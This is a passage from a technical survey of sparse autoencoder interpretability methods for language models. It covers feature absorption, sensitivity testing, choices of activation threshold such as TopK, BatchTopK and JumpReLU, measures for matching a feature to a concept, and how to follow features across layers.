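Splitting usually divides a feature in an understandable way, but Chanin and colleagues found gaps that look arbitrary. They studied whether SAEs have a latent for each initial letter, because the first letter of every word is known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and took the vector at the new word. They used a linear probe trained on these vectors as the standard for comparison.

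In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a clear detector of words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on nearly all the S words in an example prompt but not on "short". The model could spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly, so the information was in the stream. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active on that word instead.

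Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers set it to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect if they had already removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, which indicates that it had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

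This happens because of the sparsity penalty. In a simplified example, "sun" has the vector (1, 0), for "starts with S", and "short" has (1, 1), for "starts with S" plus its own identity. An SAE could learn one latent for each property, writing (1, 0) and (0, 1). On "short", both would have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn a "short" latent that writes (0.71, 0.71). On "short", this latent alone rebuilds the vector perfectly with an activation of 1.41, provided that the S latent is off. The S latent can do this by reading (1, −1), which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Training favours the second solution because 1.41 is less than 2. A penalty on the number of active latents would also favour it.

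This happens whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent for the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

Chanin and colleagues then measured how common absorption is in real SAEs. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive, and set the remaining latents to zero one at a time. If zeroing one latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other, and that latent pointed partly along the probe's direction, they counted a case of absorption. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more often in wide SAEs and in those with few active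 latents. They think their method undercounts absorption, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened.

Their method stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, instead compares how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Developers of new kinds of SAE still report results on the first-letter task, as in *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

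Absorption makes a latent for a specific word easier to find in a scan, since it is often the strongest one on that word. But the latent then carries broader features too, so removing the one for "bench" might also remove "noun", "furniture" and "starts with B", and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the result to the word itself. Absorption makes those broader features harder to find. If the furniture latent is off at "bench", a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat a bench as furniture. And because each layer has its own SAE, absorption may occur at layer 10 and not at layer 9, which would look as if the model had dropped the feature in between. A linear probe trained on the same vectors can distinguish absorption from a real loss, because it will still find the feature at layer 10 if it is there.

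Gemma Scope 2 uses the Matryoshka training method, which is meant to reduce such problems. The first part of the list of latents must rebuild the vector without the rest, so a general latent in that part has to be active even on words that have their own latent further down. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether this resolves feature splitting.

The results also depend on the target L0. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, letter latents tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many. Precision and sensitivity were best balanced at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched the linear probe.

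### Measuring sensitivity with generated text

The first-letter test works because we know that "short" starts with "s", but most latents have no such known answer to check against. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures gaps without one. For each latent, the method collects 15 short passages on which it is active and has GPT-4.1-mini write ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

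They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 were active often enough, and on short enough passages, to be tested. Most scored well. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, which a researcher would have considered well explained, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less.

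A low score could also mean that the generated texts were poor imitations. Human judges checked this by comparing texts with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

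Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for how often latents are active, and it also appeared in seven kinds of smaller SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, SAEs with more active latents scored higher. The true decline could be larger or smaller, because the filter excluded 79% of latents in the widest SAEs and 51% in the narrowest, and favours common latents that need little context.

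Tian and colleagues measure a latent's sensitivity against its own examples, whereas a token scan measures it against a word. If a latent is active only on park benches, GPT-4.1-mini will write about park benches, and the latent may score 100% even if it misses every judge's bench in the text. A researcher scanning for "bench" therefore still has to count the occurrences that the latent misses.

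## Choosing the activation threshold: from fixed quantiles to learned cut-offs

To count the occurrences of "bench" that a latent misses, a researcher needs a rule for when the latent counts as active. A scan involves three separate thresholds, although papers often refer to just "the threshold". The first is how high the activation must be at one position. The second is the share of samples, such as sentences or documents, in which a feature must be active for the scan to keep it (a 2026 scan of a Gemma model set minimums of 40% and 60%). The third is how closely the feature's activity must match the target word, as in the 95% rule for neurons in OPT.

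The first decision affects the other two, and its effect is largest when the word is rare. Suppose a word fills 1,000 of the 1,000,000 positions in a collection of text, and a researcher tries two thresholds on the same feature:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active on the word | 950 | 800 |
| Active elsewhere | 9,500 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.95% | 0.02% |
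| Precision | 9% | 80% |

The false-positive rate is the share of the other 999,000 positions on which the feature is active. It is below 1% in both columns, but these positions outnumber the word by 999 to 1. The low threshold has the better sensitivity, but its false-positive rate of 0.95% still gives ten false activations for every correct one. AUC can also be high when most activations are false, because it depends only on sensitivity and the false-positive rate. That probably helps explain why neurons in Gemma 3 4B had near-perfect AUCs for two-word phrases although their strongest activations almost never fell on the right phrase.

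A low threshold can also weaken a requirement that a feature activate in a minimum share of samples. If the 9,500 false activations are scattered at random, a 100-token sample without the word still has a 62% chance of including at least one. The feature would then meet a 60% minimum on text that never contains the word. With the high threshold, the chance of a false activation in such a sample is 2%.

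### Five rules for a single position

Most scans use one of five rules. In the formulas, f is the feature's activation at a position, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a collection of text.

| Rule | The feature is active if |
| --- | --- |
| Non-zero | f > 0 |
| Fixed value | f > c, with the same c for every feature |
| Top quantile | f > T, with T chosen so that a share q of positions exceeds it |
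| Mean plus deviations | f > μ + γσ |
| Share of the maximum | f > c × (highest f in the collection) |

The non-zero rule requires no choice of threshold, but it treats a barely positive activation like a strong one. In an SAE that uses ReLU, many weak activations are false positives. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why with a toy case. When a feature is absent, the encoder's readings scatter around zero, so a cut-off at zero lets through about half of them. Raising the cut-off removes these false positives but also shrinks true activations, because ReLU measures an activation as its distance above the cut-off. With a cut-off at 2, a true reading of 5 becomes 3.

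A fixed threshold discards weak activations without changing the strong ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used one in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. Their RouteSAE is a single SAE that serves several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a small router that picks a layer for each input. They ran it on 10 million tokens and kept only the contexts in which a feature's activation exceeded 15. They chose that value as a compromise, because higher thresholds left fewer features but those features had better interpretability scores. They also dropped every feature with fewer than four such contexts.

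A fixed threshold can mislead because activations have no common scale. At a value of 15, RouteSAE yielded more than 4,000 features, an ordinary TopK SAE more than 3,000, and a crosscoder (which encodes several layers together) only about 200. Shi and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder needs a lower threshold. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of its quality. Comparing layers raises the same problem because the model's vectors grow longer with depth, so a value that is strict at layer 3 may be lenient at layer 25.

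### Quantiles

A quantile adapts to each feature's scale. The rule became well known through Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, a study of units in image classifiers. For each unit, they chose T so that its activation exceeded T at 0.5% of all locations in a large set of labelled images. They then compared the region above T with the region that people had labelled as, say, "lamp":

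IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counted as a lamp detector if its intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset was above 0.04. The study thus has one cut-off for the first decision and another for the third. Bau and colleagues report that changing the 0.04 cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) still criticizes 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of at most 30%.

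The choice of 0.5% also affects which concepts a unit is matched with. When *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lowered the threshold for 100 random units, the kinds of concept assigned to them changed. Lowering the threshold enlarges the active region, which would favour large concepts in any case, but small concepts also gained overlap. The paper attributes this to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation. If so, a single cut-off shows only part of what a unit does.

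For words, a quantile has a more basic problem, because it fixes the number of active positions regardless of how often the word occurs. The top 0.1% of a million positions is 1,000. This is the high threshold in the earlier example, with 800 correct and 200 false activations, and it works there because the word also occurs 1,000 times. If a token occurs 10,000 times, even a perfect detector can be active on only 1,000 of those occurrences, so its sensitivity can't exceed 10%. If a token occurs only 100 times and all 1,000 positions are active, precision can't exceed 10%.

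No single quantile can suit all the latents of an SAE, because their densities differ so much. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by density and found that they roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. On the curve fitted for a model the size of GPT-2 small, the densest latent is active about 1,300 times as often as the one at rank 10,000. Ayonrinde also built the quantile into an SAE by giving each latent a quota of tokens in every batch, with quotas that follow this curve. This keeps every latent in use, but a latent for "bench" would have to be active on some tokens even in a batch that doesn't mention benches.

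### Averages and maxima

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) compares three rules for setting thresholds on latents that respond to harmful prompts: quantiles, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the maximum.

Their quantile thresholds were the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of each latent's activations. If a latent is active on 0.1% of positions and the percentiles include the zeros, all three thresholds are zero, which is the same as using the non-zero rule.

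The mean and standard deviation also depend on density. If a latent has an activation of 5 on a share p of positions and 0 everywhere else, its mean is 5p and its standard deviation is 5√(p(1 − p)). With γ = 3, the threshold is 0.48 if p is 0.1%, 1.54 if p is 1%, and exactly 5 if p is 10%. Such a latent would never exceed its own threshold if it were active on a tenth of positions, however consistent it was. The rule comes from bell-shaped data, where a value three standard deviations above the mean is rare. SAE activations are mostly zeros with a long tail, so γ = 3 doesn't have the same meaning for them.

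A threshold set as a share of the maximum activation is easy to understand, but it depends on a single value. More text can only raise the maximum, so a latent that met the rule on a small sample may fail it on a large one. Aswal and Hudelot also tried the maximum itself as the threshold, which no activation in the data used to set it can exceed. The rule makes more sense when the reference activation comes from the same passage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, looked for the shortest ending of a passage that still produced at least half of a latent's activation in the full passage.

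Averages can also mislead in the second decision. Aswal and Hudelot discarded every latent with a mean activation of 0.005 or less as "dead", which left 473 of 8,192. A mean depends on both how strongly and how often a latent activates. A latent with an activation of 5 on one position in 10,000 has a mean of 0.0005, so this threshold would remove a good detector for a rare word. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead only if it has not activated in 10 million tokens.

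### TopK and BatchTopK

Here, z is a latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying any cut-off. Newer SAEs have a built-in cut-off, so a latent can output zero even when z is above zero.

Gao and colleagues' TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. This removes weak activations, so their TopK latents had fewer spurious activations than comparable ReLU latents. They also automatically generated short text patterns to predict when each latent activates. The patterns for TopK latents matched over 1.5 times as large a share of the true activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false predictions.

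The drawback is that whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' pre-activations. With k = 50, a "bench" latent with a pre-activation of 4 is active if it ranks 50th at that position and inactive if it ranks 51st. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence after training by replacing TopK with a fixed threshold, set so that k latents are active on average rather than exactly k at every position. Gao and colleagues had tested the same kind of replacement. Reconstruction was no worse than with TopK as long as fewer latents were active on average than in training, but it was worse when more were active.

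Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the limit during training. For a batch of n positions, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch. Take k = 2 and a batch of two positions:

| Position | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "bench" | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| "the" | 3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 3, 0.5 | 3 |

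This gives more latents to positions that need them. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80, and reconstructions were better than with TopK on both models tested. But the latents a position keeps now also depend on the other positions in its batch. If "bench" shares its batch with a position whose pre-activations are 9, 8, 7 and 2, the four largest in the batch are 9, 8, 7 and 6, so "bench" keeps one latent instead of three, although its vector is the same. In real batches of thousands of positions, the cut-off moves far less, but latents close to it can still switch on or off.

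For use after training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore fix the cut-off:

θ = average, over many batches, of the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps

All latents share this θ. It ranged from 0.741 to 0.787 in the six SAEs of *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), so it was fairly stable across training runs. But a shared value has the same weakness as any fixed value. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that it can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE.

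In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) gives each latent its own threshold instead. The study needed to know which latents of a BatchTopK SAE tend to be active together, and those counts would be hard to reproduce if each decision depended on the batch. The calibration has three steps:

1. Run the SAE on 5 million tokens with BatchTopK and record how often each latent is active.
2. For each latent i, find the threshold θ(i) that its pre-activation exceeds equally often.
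3. From then on, count latent i as active wherever its pre-activation is above θ(i), whatever else is in the batch.

Levinson calls this an equal-error-rate criterion. If both rules pick the same number of positions, the number picked only by BatchTopK equals the number picked only by the threshold. The two rules may still pick different positions, and the new threshold keeps the density BatchTopK gave the latent, even if that density was wrong. The threshold is also unreliable for rare words, because a latent that is active once in a million tokens has only about five activations in the calibration text to set it.

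### JumpReLU and the price of an activation

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training:

f(i) = z(i) if z(i) > θ(i), and 0 otherwise

Unlike ReLU, it leaves everything above the threshold unchanged, so a reading of 5 stays 5. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

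There is a technical obstacle. Moving θ(i) by a tiny amount usually changes nothing for a given vector, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move it. The average loss over many vectors does change smoothly, though, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

slope = (average of I(i) where z(i) = θ(i), minus λ) × p(θ(i))

Here I(i) is the reduction in squared error from activating latent i when its pre-activation is at the threshold, and p(θ(i)) is the probability density of pre-activations at that point. Training estimates both from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The slope is zero when the average reduction in error equals λ, the penalty for each activation, so the threshold settles there.

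For a latent that overlaps with no other, an activation of z reduces the squared error by z². If the penalty λ for switching a latent on is 4, the learned threshold is 2. An activation of 1.5 would reduce the error by only 2.25, less than the penalty, while an activation of 3 would reduce it by 9. But if half of the activation comes from overlap with features that other latents already cover, switching the latent on overshoots by as much as it corrects, so the error doesn't change. Latents that often pick up such overlap therefore need a higher threshold than others, which a single value for all latents can't provide.

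*Sparse but Wrong* compares JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. As the average number of active latents grows, JumpReLU thresholds spread further apart, which the paper gives as one reason why JumpReLU performs better than BatchTopK when many latents are active. The thresholds also rise, although one would expect lower thresholds to let more latents through. The encoder biases rise too, and the higher thresholds may only compensate for them. A threshold of 2 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every SAE.

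Learned thresholds also make it harder to get a chosen number of active latents. Researchers using Rajamanoharan and colleagues' penalty have to try several values of λ to reach the number they want. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a penalty with an explicit target of 256 active latents, but added noise to the pre-activations during training. At the two noisiest settings, the SAEs ended up with 122 and 203. TopK and BatchTopK would have kept to the target by construction.

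JumpReLU is still used, for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that both JumpReLU and TopK produce some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret. These latents made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents, but a researcher may still need to filter them out.

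### The first token

Whatever the threshold rule, most researchers leave out the first position of each text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that in the middle layers of nearly every model it tested, a few coordinates of the vector at this position take on extreme values, whichever token comes first. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts that hardly occur in the training data. Attention at the first position can only attend to that position, so it applies the same fixed transformation in every text. The result turns the vector towards a direction that a feed-forward network then amplifies enormously.

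A feature whose direction overlaps even slightly with such a vector can have a huge activation that has nothing to do with the word. Suppose the collection of a million positions consists of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a feature has an activation of 5 on each of the 1,000 occurrences of its word and 500 at the start of every document. Half of the maximum is 250, and the mean plus three standard deviations is about 48, so the word passes neither threshold. The top 0.1% of positions are all first positions, so that rule misses the word too. The word still passes the non-zero rule and a low fixed threshold, but so do the 1,000 false activations.

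Excluding only the start-of-text marker isn't always enough. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) studied a related effect, the unusually strong attention from later positions to the first one, and found it in models without a marker too. In those models, the position to exclude holds a real word. If the target is "I" at the start of a sentence, the researcher can put another sentence in front of it so that the target isn't in the excluded position.

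Excluding the first position may not be enough for scans of punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes a similar process at full stops and line breaks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced the eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models that mix two kinds of attention. The extreme values appeared at "Summer" and the first full stop, but not at the second.

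### Measuring the match with a word

The third decision needs a measure of how well a feature's activity fits the target, and many common measures are unreliable. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of them. Each compares a unit's activations on a set of inputs with labels that mark where a concept is present. The test starts from the correct concept and spoils the labels in one of two ways:

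- The missing labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, as if the concept were too broad.

A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, both on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. Five of the 18 measures passed, and this table lists them first. It shows the percentage of real units whose score fell.

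| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| F1 score | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Share of inputs with the concept that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |

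AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues call the sixth measure "recall" and the seventh "precision" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. In a token scan, the unit serves as a detector of the word, so the sixth measure is precision and the seventh is sensitivity (recall), as defined earlier.

The sixth row shows why checking a feature's strongest examples is not enough. This check tests only whether the concept is present where the unit is active, so labels elsewhere don't affect the result. In Oikarinen and colleagues' example, a unit responds to pictures of dogs and cats but not to those of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, yet "animal" fits every active picture as well as "pet" does. Similarly, the strongest examples of a latent for park benches all contain the word "bench", but they don't show that the latent is inactive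 on judges' benches.

Adding a few random inputs doesn't fix this. Several automatic methods for scoring descriptions use an even mix of the strongest examples and random ones. With that mix, the share of units for which correlation detected the extra labels fell from 99.9% to 60.3%. Many SAE scans use a contrastive ranking, by the difference in average activation, but this also fails, because it doesn't detect missing labels.

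Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. When a simulated concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except their "recall" responded to the extra labels. For rarer concepts, accuracy and AUC barely changed. The word that fills 1,000 of a million positions shows why. A feature that is never active is wrong on only those 1,000 positions, so its accuracy is 99.9%, compared with 99.0% for the low threshold, which makes 9,550 errors. F1 is 0.17 for the low threshold and 0.80 for the high one. IoU is 0.09 and 0.67, and it always ranks features in the same order as F1, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

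Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, on units with a known function, correlation was best at telling right descriptions from wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity came second, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change its score a lot. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, and recall 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues think that measures using the full activations do better because a cut-off discards information, and because it is hard to find a single cut-off that works for all units.

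### Whether any rule is better founded

JumpReLU's cut-off has the strongest justification of these, because each threshold balances a measurable benefit against a stated penalty. But the benefit is a more accurate reconstruction of the model's vectors, and the researcher still chooses the penalty, λ. The calculation doesn't involve "school" or "bench" specifically. The five simpler rules are conventions, and values such as 15, 0.5% or three standard deviations come from experience with particular models.

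When the target is a known word, the text can be labelled automatically, and the labels can be used to set the threshold directly. Researchers usually pick the threshold with the best F1 score, or the lowest one that reaches a required precision, on one part of the text and report the results on another. Training a linear probe does much the same when it sets the constant b. The resulting precision still depends on how common the word is in the text.

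A researcher can rank candidates by correlation, which needs no activation threshold. Density floors do depend on a threshold, so the practical safeguard is to repeat the scan at several thresholds and check whether the same features pass.

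## Following a feature across layers, from 2024

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a feature that one layer writes should stay readable at every later layer unless something cancels it. If that were generally true, the feature for "bench" would switch on at some layer and stay on, and a scan would only have to find where it starts. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) expected this. To check, they needed latents that keep their meaning from layer to layer. In SAEs trained separately on each layer, latent 300 at layer 5 has no particular connection with latent 300 at layer 6.

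### One autoencoder for every layer

The multi-layer SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE trained on vectors from all layers, with each vector treated as a separate example, so 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. After training, a researcher can pass the vector at "bench" from each layer through the same encoder and see where a given latent is active. Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer, and the reconstructions were about as accurate.

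For each latent and token, Lawson and colleagues turned the activations into a distribution over layers:

share of layer l = activation at layer l / sum of activations at all layers

They then calculated the variance of the layer number, weighted by these shares. The variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Suppose a "bench" latent is active on two occurrences of the word:

| Where the latent is active | Variance for each occurrence | Variance over both |
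| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally at layers 3 to 9, both times | 4 | 4 |
| Only at layer 3 the first time, only at layer 9 the second | 0 | 9 |

The results looked more like the second row, whereas a feature that stays readable would look more like the first. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for one latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so most latents were not tied to a particular layer. But the variance for one latent on one token was only about 1–10% of that latent's total. A latent was often active at a single layer for one token and at a different layer for another. Most of the experiments used Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results.

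This is surprising, because neighbouring layers have fairly similar vectors, especially in larger models. One possible explanation is that the stream's coordinates change with depth, so a fixed direction stops matching a feature that is still there. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using the tuned lens to translate every layer's vectors into the final layer's coordinates before encoding them. The variance for one latent fell to about 37–41% of the total, and single tokens accounted for somewhat more of it, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

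The SAE might also have learned several copies of a feature, each for different layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with very similar directions, which is evidence against close copies, but this check would miss copies of a feature whose direction changes a lot between layers. A third possible cause, which they did not test, is the TopK rule. Their SAEs kept only the 32 most active latents per vector, so a latent can drop out at a later layer just because others have become more active.

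So the result doesn't establish that the model deletes the information. Li and Subramani's probes, trained separately for each layer, could still identify about three quarters of lexemes at the end of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) gives another reason to think that much of the change between layers is re-expression. Yoo approximated each layer with simple maps that work on one position at a time, each fitted to a group of similar vectors. The changes these maps predicted pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the real ones. When the approximation replaced the real layer, larger errors in the approximation tended to go with larger changes in the model's output. The average rank correlations were 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that most of each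 update restates what is already there, and that the important computation is in the remainder. That may go too far, because the feed-forward network also works on one position at a time, so the maps could be reproducing features that it has just created.

### Why raw activations mislead

Even a feature that keeps its direction can seem to appear at a late layer, because the vectors grow longer with depth. An activation is the length of the vector multiplied by its cosine with the feature's direction (if that direction has length 1). With a threshold of 30, a scan finds this feature only at the later layer:

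| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the vector | 50 | 200 |
| Cosine with the feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Activation | 10 | 40 |
| Above 30? | No | Yes |

Lawson and colleagues confirmed that average length rises with depth in the models they studied. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found that the thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 rise with it, so training had already partly adjusted for the increase.

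One remedy is to divide each vector by its length, which turns activations into cosines, but this can make an unchanged feature seem to fade. If no layer changes the feature after the earlier one, its activation is still 10 at the later layer, while its cosine drops from 0.2 to 0.05. The raw activation is better for checking whether anything has removed the feature, and the cosine is better for judging how visible it is to the next layer, since most models rescale the vector before each attention and feed-forward step. Dividing by the layer's average vector length is a compromise that preserves differences in strength between positions.

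Vectors at one layer also tend to share a large component, which makes unrelated vectors look similar. For example, (8, 1) and (8, −1) have a cosine of 0.97. If the layer's mean is (8, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Because the mean depends on the sample of text, this step, called centring, also removes part of any feature that is active nearly everywhere in the sample. In a collection of school reports, it could remove part of the "school" feature.

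Researchers at Google DeepMind used centred vectors to test how much of the context each layer uses. They cut texts to the last five tokens and compared the vectors at the final token with those from the full text. The two were most similar in the early layers and diverged gradually until about layer 10. Early layers therefore mainly use nearby tokens, although the effect was weaker for punctuation and common words. A feature for "bench" that depends on a courtroom mentioned a paragraph earlier is more likely to appear after those layers.

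A researcher can also leave the vectors unchanged and choose a threshold for each layer, for instance the one with the best F1 score on labelled text. Precision and sensitivity then mean the same thing at every layer. However, this method hides changes in strength, because a feature that shrinks to a tenth of its size can still pass if its threshold shrinks too. It also requires fitting 30 thresholds for 30 layers, and for a rare word some of them will be based on only a handful of examples.

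### Matching latents between layers

Researchers who already have an SAE for every layer can try to link latents across layers. The method that takes the least compute is to compare the latents' decoder directions, which requires no further training and no running the model on text.

Balagansky and colleagues' method pairs each latent with exactly one latent at the next layer, choosing the pairs that minimize the total squared difference between their weights. Before pairing, it multiplies each latent's written direction by the latent's threshold and divides the encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. If two "bench" latents both write (0.6, 0.8) but have thresholds of 2 and 3, the method compares (1.2, 1.6) with (1.8, 2.4). This scaling accounts for the growing length of the vectors, and it improved the matches.

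Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by having a language model compare the automatic descriptions of paired latents. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, almost no pairs had the same meaning. From about layer 10 the matches improved, and latents stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. The early failure may come from the SAEs, whose average number of active latents jumps between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. The method worked better when the SAEs had similar averages.

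Forcing every latent into a pair also creates matches where there are none. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped that requirement. For a latent with direction d, they take the latent with the highest cosine:

match = the latent k for which d · d(k) is largest

They search three places: the residual stream one layer earlier, the output of the current layer's attention, and the output of its feed-forward network. The scores suggest where the feature came from:

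| Best match in the earlier stream | Best match in attention or feed-forward output | Likely origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and processed |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the features' origins were often unclear up to layer 5 and fairly stable from layer 6 to 15. More features carried over after layer 15, and fewer new ones appeared after layer 18.

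An earlier study of GPT-2 small, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024), seems to find the opposite. It matched latents by the correlation of their activations over 10 million tokens. A latent for "panic" had a close counterpart at each layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between successive layers. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer with a correlation of at least 0.95, and in the later layers 80% had none. Some of the disagreement must come from how the studies defined a match, because a correlation of 0.95 requires nearly identical activity, while Laptev and colleagues counted a feature as carried over if its closest match was active on the same token. The models differ too, so neither study's figure shows how long features last in general.

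Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the lost features were still in the stream but missing from the next SAE. They searched the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct and found no sign of the features. They suggest that such features split or merge. In one chain, a latent at layer 5 responded to "special" in several contexts, and a related latent at layer 7 responded mainly to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. As with feature splitting within one layer, a scan that followed only the later latent would show a drop in sensitivity.

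Similar directions are good evidence that two latents are linked, but many linked latents have different directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked at combinations of a latent in the earlier stream and a latent in the feed-forward output that together predict a latent in the next layer's stream. They removed the feed-forward latent and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, the effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 combinations. In 88.0% of these, neither latent had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target, and in 62.1%, neither reached even 0.4. When the feed-forward latent had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, the effect was strong 70.2% of the time.

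A partial check on Gemma 3 4B gave a milder result. Of the strong combinations, 53.6% fell below 0.7 and only 18.9% fell below 0.4. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates on Gemma, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for Pythia.

A latent may lack a counterpart at the next layer because of chance in SAE training rather than anything in the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs for Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points and found that they learned different features. Their latents matched less well as the SAEs got larger, and better with longer training. A researcher can estimate how often chance causes a failed match by training two SAEs on the same layer and matching their latents with each other.

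### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning latents for several layers at once. It has an encoder E(l) and a decoder D(l) for each layer l, but only one list of activations z:

z = S(ReLU(E(1) · x(1) + … + E(L) · x(L) + b))
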